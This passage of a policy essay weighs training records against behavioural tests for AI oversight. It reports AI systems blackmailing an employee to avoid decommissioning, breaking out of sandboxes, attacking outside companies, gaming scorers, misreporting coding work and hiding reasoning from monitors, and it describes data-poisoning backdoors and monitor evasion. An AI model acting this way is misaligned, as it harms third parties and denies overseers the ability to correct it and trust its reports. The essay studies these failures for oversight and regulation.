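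They got a similar result in fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse the same requests otherwise. In another experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the data.

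A process rule that limits the share of unvetted data would offer little protection, because the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Checking a sample would not help much either. If all the documents were of similar length, the data set would contain about 155 million. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned document, and would need to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance. The second-level audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which include subsets of the training data, would therefore probably miss an attack like this.

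A developer could instead run an automated filter over all the data. That would probably catch long stretches of gibberish, but not poisoned documents that read like normal text. Records of where each document came from would help if users later discovered a trigger. The developer could search the stored data for it, find the source and check which other models had trained on the same documents.

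The largest of these models was far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model that large or for a more complicated backdoor. Still, the trend gives no reason to think that a bigger data set would protect a model.

### When a developer trains on cases like the test

In all of these experiments, the training causes the fault. Training can also improve a test score while leaving most of the fault in place. The best evidence of this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that the employee who is about to decommission it is having an affair. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes tried to blackmail the employee. Two related tests gave the model a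 chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by mistake, some other part of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was chat, with no tasks in which the model used tools on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, probably from science fiction. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

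That diagnosis shows that searching a training record for a bad reward or a harmful example can miss the cause of misalignment. Here the cause was something missing from the training, and an assessor could have noticed it only by comparing the training with the ways people were starting to use the model.

Anthropic first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to act unethically. This had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then produced new transcripts with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, and the model learned much more from them.

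They also built a very different data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across the three tests after each kind of training.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
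| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two models did equally well on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. In that audit, training on cases like the tests had not reduced misalignment, while the model trained on advice got the best overall result. They call training on cases like the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

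Anthropic used that method for two models it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever used blackmail in the test, and neither did Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such cases. But in situations unlike those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 also suggest that it contributed.

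A regulator who saw only the blackmail scores, without knowing which model had trained on similar cases, would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other. This is probably the clearest example so far of evidence about training changing how a test result should be interpreted. To provide that evidence, the developer would only have to disclose which tests, or close imitations of them, it used in training.

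The same experiment also supports product-based assurance, because a behavioural test exposed the difference. An assessor with a good private test might have found the problem without any records. If the test is published, though, the assessor has to ask the developer whether the model was trained on anything similar.

Reading the training data would not have been enough to predict which method worked. In the advice data set, the most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. To predict this from the data, an assessor would have had to notice a difference in quality between two sets of broadly sensible advice.

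Training on material even less like the tests also helped. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations brought a smaller improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

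These results come from one company, mostly from its small and medium-sized models, and the company designed the audits itself. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in a model whose training encourages it. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations where Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic about the same company's efforts. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, an assessor should be cautious about good scores even when the developer has avoided training on anything that resembles the test.

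Targeted training sometimes generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in behavioural audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have made a narrow fix less likely to succeed. An assessor who learns that a developer trained on cases like those in the test should therefore give the score less weight and look for a test the developer did not use, but should not assume that the model has learned only the test.

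### Training that makes reasoning harder to read

Overseers who read a model's chain of thought can sometimes catch what a test misses. A model's monitorability is how well overseers can tell what it is doing from its actions, reasoning text and other traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and research institutes asked developers to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability.

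OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines which decisions affect how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. It uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do this could also plan misconduct without writing the plan down. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning text contains, since a model that does this well could leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

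Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI describes the measures of both abilities as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

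Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so a rule against them would amount to a rule against better models. Requiring developers to measure monitorability before and after a major change would be more realistic. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, two on the quality of the reasoning text and two on how well monitoring works. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

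A developer can also affect the reasoning text directly by making the reward depend on it. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run of this kind that was not part of any released model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A developer who tracked only the reasoning text in the first run would have seen what looked like a large drop in hacking, even though hacking had increased.

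A limited amount of such training may do little damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text in some of its reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Both the investigation and the review depended on OpenAI being able to establish what it had graded.

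Outsiders cannot check how most models were trained. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but its developer may have published little about its training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* points out that Qwen's developers gave few details about a reinforcement learning stage that plausibly used most of the computing power after pretraining.

The relationship between rewards is the closest thing to a usable predictor in this area. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* considers training in which one reward depends on the reasoning text and another on the final output. If a model can earn both by reasoning openly towards a correct answer, training should keep the text informative. If the rewards conflict, for example when the model is rewarded for planting a backdoor in code but penalised for mentioning it, the model has an incentive to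 keep its real reasoning out of the text. The researchers classified pairs of rewards in this way before training, and the classification predicted how training affected monitorability in two tasks, one involving backdoored code and the other tracking a sequence of coin flips.

An assessor could apply this idea to a developer's reward code before testing the model. But two simple tasks are little evidence on which to base a regulation, and it is much harder to tell whether rewards conflict when a developer uses thousands of different tasks.

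### The case against fixing rules on training methods

None of these experiments has found a feature of training that predicts misalignment reliably enough for a law to ban that feature. They also cover a narrow range of models. The largest study of emergent misalignment used GPT-4o and four families of open models, and most of the open models did not show the effect consistently. Kutasov and colleagues studied only Claude, and the result on Gemini's reasoning text comes from one small run.

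Training methods also change faster than most laws. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* reported that models quickly lost control over their reasoning text as they received more post-training. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training, could increase that control. The studies may have used different models and methods, but a regulator who acted on the first might have encouraged a practice that the second gives reason to worry about. Anthropic's safety training went out of date in a similar way. Chat data was good enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but inadequate once they used it as an agent.

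A rule based on today's methods could forbid a remedy. A ban on rewarding or penalising reasoning text, which might seem sensible after the Gemini result, would rule out harmful training but also the method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026). This method rewards reasoning text that is informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. The paper reports that it improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor.

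Rules about the content of training data could go wrong in the same way. One instruction that Kutasov and colleagues tested begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". They report that placing it before examples of very good behaviour during training reduced misalignment further. A filter that removed every ruthless instruction would also remove this one.

These objections are strongest against what Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based rules, which prescribe or forbid particular steps. They are weaker against a duty to keep and explain records, because a developer who has to disclose that the reward depended on reasoning text can still use Bakker and Anwar's method. A fixed list of required records could also become outdated. Before the work on subliminal learning, a regulator would have had less reason to ask which model wrote a set of arithmetic solutions. A law could instead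 require developers to keep enough information to reconstruct a training run, and let assessors decide later which parts they need.

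## What has been seen in frontier models

In the auditing games, researchers knew which faults they had planted. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real frontier model, but real models can show faults that nobody planted. By December 2026, the evidence included tests before release, records of ordinary use and several incidents in which models attacked other people's computers.

### Models that suspect a test

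The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A year earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models. The tests differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

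AISI's 96% figure does not show that suspicion of being tested changed what Mythos 5.2 did. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a cautious model might do the same during real work. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of real tasks too, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests could still be representative. If it did so in only 2% of real tasks, it could behave well almost only when it was being tested. AISI's figure covers only tests, so we cannot use it to tell which case applies.

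A model that suspects it is being tested can also look better or worse than it is. In work that Hobbhahn summarises, removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. But a model may take risks if it believes it is in a simulation where no real person can be hurt.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that treating a situation as a test affects their behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and this seemed to influence a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of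 evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

### Whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5, a model from earlier in 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic cautions that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

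Rough arithmetic shows how much of the improvement suspicion might explain. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of scenarios. It would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring the average down to 3.1%. If it suspected a test in only 43%, it would still misbehave in about 22%. Only AISI's figure is therefore high enough to account for the whole improvement. Anthropic's is more relevant because it counts only cases in which awareness seemed to affect a choice, but neither figure comes from the sandbox scenarios.

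Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although Opus 5.5 scored lower on evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2's greater awareness therefore seems to have made little difference to the result of this test, which is somewhat reassuring.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer models on situations like those in the test, as it had with Sonnet 4.5. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems, the company added tests for that behaviour and expanded its alignment training. Only its training records could show how closely the new training resembled the sandbox scenarios.

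The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also did better when Anthropic recreated one of those attacks. They were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' restraint. Several models improved on more than one test, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

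A more direct experiment would alter the model's activations so that it stopped treating the scenario as a test, then measure its behaviour again. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, points to work of this kind on the earlier Mythos Preview. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to run such experiments.

### One test for many models

A behavioural test is most useful when an assessor can give it to every model. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat in the same 25 scenarios.

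| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An assessor can see that the last two models have a problem without consulting a training record. A developer's general reputation or safety policies are also a poor substitute for testing. One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, and an assessor who judged both by the company's practices would have had little reason to expect that difference.

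The high rates are more informative than the low ones, because a model that cheats in only 0.8% of runs may be honest, may recognise the scenarios or may have trained on similar ones. Results also depend on the scenario. In an earlier set of tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. But when it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI warned that models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates such results.

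Records of real use avoid the problem of staged tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded oversight in about as many. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. These are fairly ordinary faults, and a sample of this size would probably miss much rarer ones.

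Developers also see misconduct in the agents they use internally. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the study. Outsiders with access to company records can therefore learn about misconduct that a test of the released model might never reveal, although a count of incidents does not give a failure rate.

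### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got out anyway and searched for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

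METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people and often wrote openly about their plans. Their behaviour was therefore closer to reward hacking than to a model hiding its aims from its developer.

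Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after a security tool had flagged odd activity on OpenAI's systems. Earlier, in late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board. On 27 June staff looked into an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal server, but they restarted the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

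ExploitGym measures ability, so its scores could not show whether a model would attack a real company. OpenAI created a test of that tendency only after the incident, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testing the bare model can therefore produce very different results from testing the product people use, and the incident involved something closer to the bare model.

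Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. That is right about the main model, which had no release and so no pre-release tests. But a behavioural test with an impossible task and a way out of the sandbox might have exposed the habit in May, if someone had thought to run it and OpenAI had kept the test properly isolated.

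OpenAI found much more of the explanation in the training records. It searched millions of recorded runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Agents also earned rewards for tampering with their surroundings when the tools they expected did not work.

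During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. An assessor who saw only the overall rate would have missed the change. Evaluation records also helped, by showing that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the ExploitGym tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Apparently impossible tasks seem to have pushed the agents towards cheating.

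A tendency that grows during training may still have other causes. A stronger test would be to retrain a copy without the flawed tasks and see whether it attacked anything. OpenAI also knew what to look for when it searched the records, so they would have been harder to interpret in June.

The explanation from training is the most useful process evidence in this case, but nobody independent has confirmed it. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the use of message boards in training since May from their review. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to Platformer, three researchers did the work over six days, and OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail.

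### Attacks by Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had been running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

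In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

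The test may be partly to blame. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its account of AISI's technical report that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was also unsure when, or how far, the agent understood that its actions were real.

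Later experiments make it harder to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did similar things, though less prominently. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

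In an earlier AISI exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. Even so, the July incident was more severe than AISI had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Anthropic had its own incidents with the same model and three others. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

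At first Anthropic described these incidents as mostly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make the setting look more real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Assessors should be equally careful about relying on a model's written statements that it suspects a test.

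Training records were less helpful here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but their frequency did not increase during training, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage them. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but adding more alignment training reduced the habit on a test it had held back.

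### Faults found only in company records

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth by accident in August, when it was collecting material for METR and came across transcripts the search had missed. In that incident, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out an attack. An assessor could not have learned of it by testing the finished Opus 4.6.

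Some training errors are just as hard to see from outside. In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical mistake had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. As with OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning text, an assessor would want to know this before relying on the model's written reasoning. A tester could find the reasoning uninformative, but would need the developer's logs to learn that the reward code had access to it and in how many episodes.

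Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence in its safety argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It argues that experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the specific training its models received each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify more confidence than any one alone, although a model that recognised both training and tests could undermine several of them at once.

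After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*System Card* for Mythos 5.1, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the newer model (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Outside review of Anthropic's argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed it for METR using only the company's internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether the argument was sound, but that is not the same as checking the training records that part of it depends on.

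### How experts expect oversight to change

Two months before the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people would remain able to audit models, monitor them and investigate their failures. The study, done for AISI, drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concluded that the conditions that make current oversight possible are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Existing methods mostly work, but they depend on features of today's models that developers may not keep, such as reasoning written in ordinary text.

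AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports informed opinion rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed about several important points. One was whether developers will replace written reasoning with reasoning that happens entirely inside the network, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence about a model. Another was whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. If so, an assessor would need less proof that the model itself was aligned.

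The experts also disagreed on two points that affect how much weight product tests and training records deserve. Some doubted that staged temptations, which developers use to draw out misconduct before release, provide meaningful evidence about a model. The experts also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest and open will remain so in real use. If it will not, a record of such training is weak evidence about the deployed model.

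By December AISI had measurements to compare with these expectations. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

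In another test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If its refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These tests measured what models could do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do such things unasked. Together with Anthropic's results, the tests suggest that a model can become less inclined to break rules but better at breaking them unnoticed.

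### Misalignment that nobody notices

In the same personal comment about planted goals, Jordan Taylor wrote that overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. That may be true, but nobody can calculate the share they catch without knowing how many they miss. A list of incidents leaves out misalignment that nobody has noticed, so it cannot show how common such misalignment is.

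The known incidents were also especially easy to notice. OpenAI's agents took down an internal server and broke into another company, and AISI's agents sent unusual amounts of data across its network. A model that did slightly worse work on safety research, or gave subtly biased advice, would not set off the same alarms. Public incidents are therefore better evidence about reckless behaviour than about careful concealment.

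Developers can search old transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time, but they mostly find the kinds of incident they search for. After its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook another large attack of the same kind, but little evidence about misconduct that did not involve the internet, because the first scan excluded 98% of the transcripts. The reviewer also belonged to the same family of models as those under review. AISI searched about 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

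Such searches are possible only because the developer or tester kept the transcripts. Anthropic found the January attack about seven months later, after it had released several newer models.

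## What laws and company rules now examine

The main laws on frontier AI make developers assess their models and describe their training, but mostly let them decide which transcripts and training logs to keep. Training compute usually determines which models these laws cover, but the laws require much less detail about what developers rewarded during training. During 2026 several companies and researchers proposed examining training more closely, especially after AI agents attacked outside organisations in July.

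### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model should be left out, and the European Commission can add a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. Lawmakers chose a threshold based on the training process mainly as a stand-in for capability, which is a property of the product.

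Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation on their training methods, main design choices, the sources and filtering of their data, and what they designed the model to optimise. The last item comes closest to covering the reward. But a developer could describe it accurately in a paragraph, for example by explaining that an automatic grader runs each program through a set of checks, without revealing that the model could edit those checks.

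Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk. Signatories also report on each model, including a high-level account of its training method and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code also requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. This duty covers the finished model but not the training logs.

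Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Source code could plausibly include reward code, so the Commission may be able to examine much more of the training than developers routinely have to document.

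However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers models that never leave the company, such as the internal research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

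A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. One provision deals directly with hidden misalignment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. But this duty begins only once the developer notices the deception.

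*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence is meant to inform later laws. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is management-based regulation, because the law sets no standard for an acceptable reward, data set or test score.

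In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a developer that never committed to reviewing its reward code cannot be fined for failing to review it.

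New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Illinois' SB 315 goes further on outside checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frameworks. The auditor has a reason to ask for evidence that training data was inspected if the developer's framework includes a commitment to inspect it, but otherwise the audit may not cover training at all.

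Companies have started writing documents to show how they comply with these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet both SB 53 and the EU's Code. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. State law has therefore had some effect on models that customers can't use, although OpenAI decides which internal models the framework covers.

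### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published much more detailed guidelines for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues had argued in March that safety cases should rely more on evidence from development.

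卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes what the documentation should cover:

- To prevent misalignment, people and automated tools review the training data, adjust the graders, and find and repair tasks on which a model could cheat. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- To contain the model, engineers secure both the sandbox and the systems that run it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They store tamper-proof transcripts of what agents do in training, testing and internal use.
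- To catch misconduct, monitors look for known types of it during the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically.

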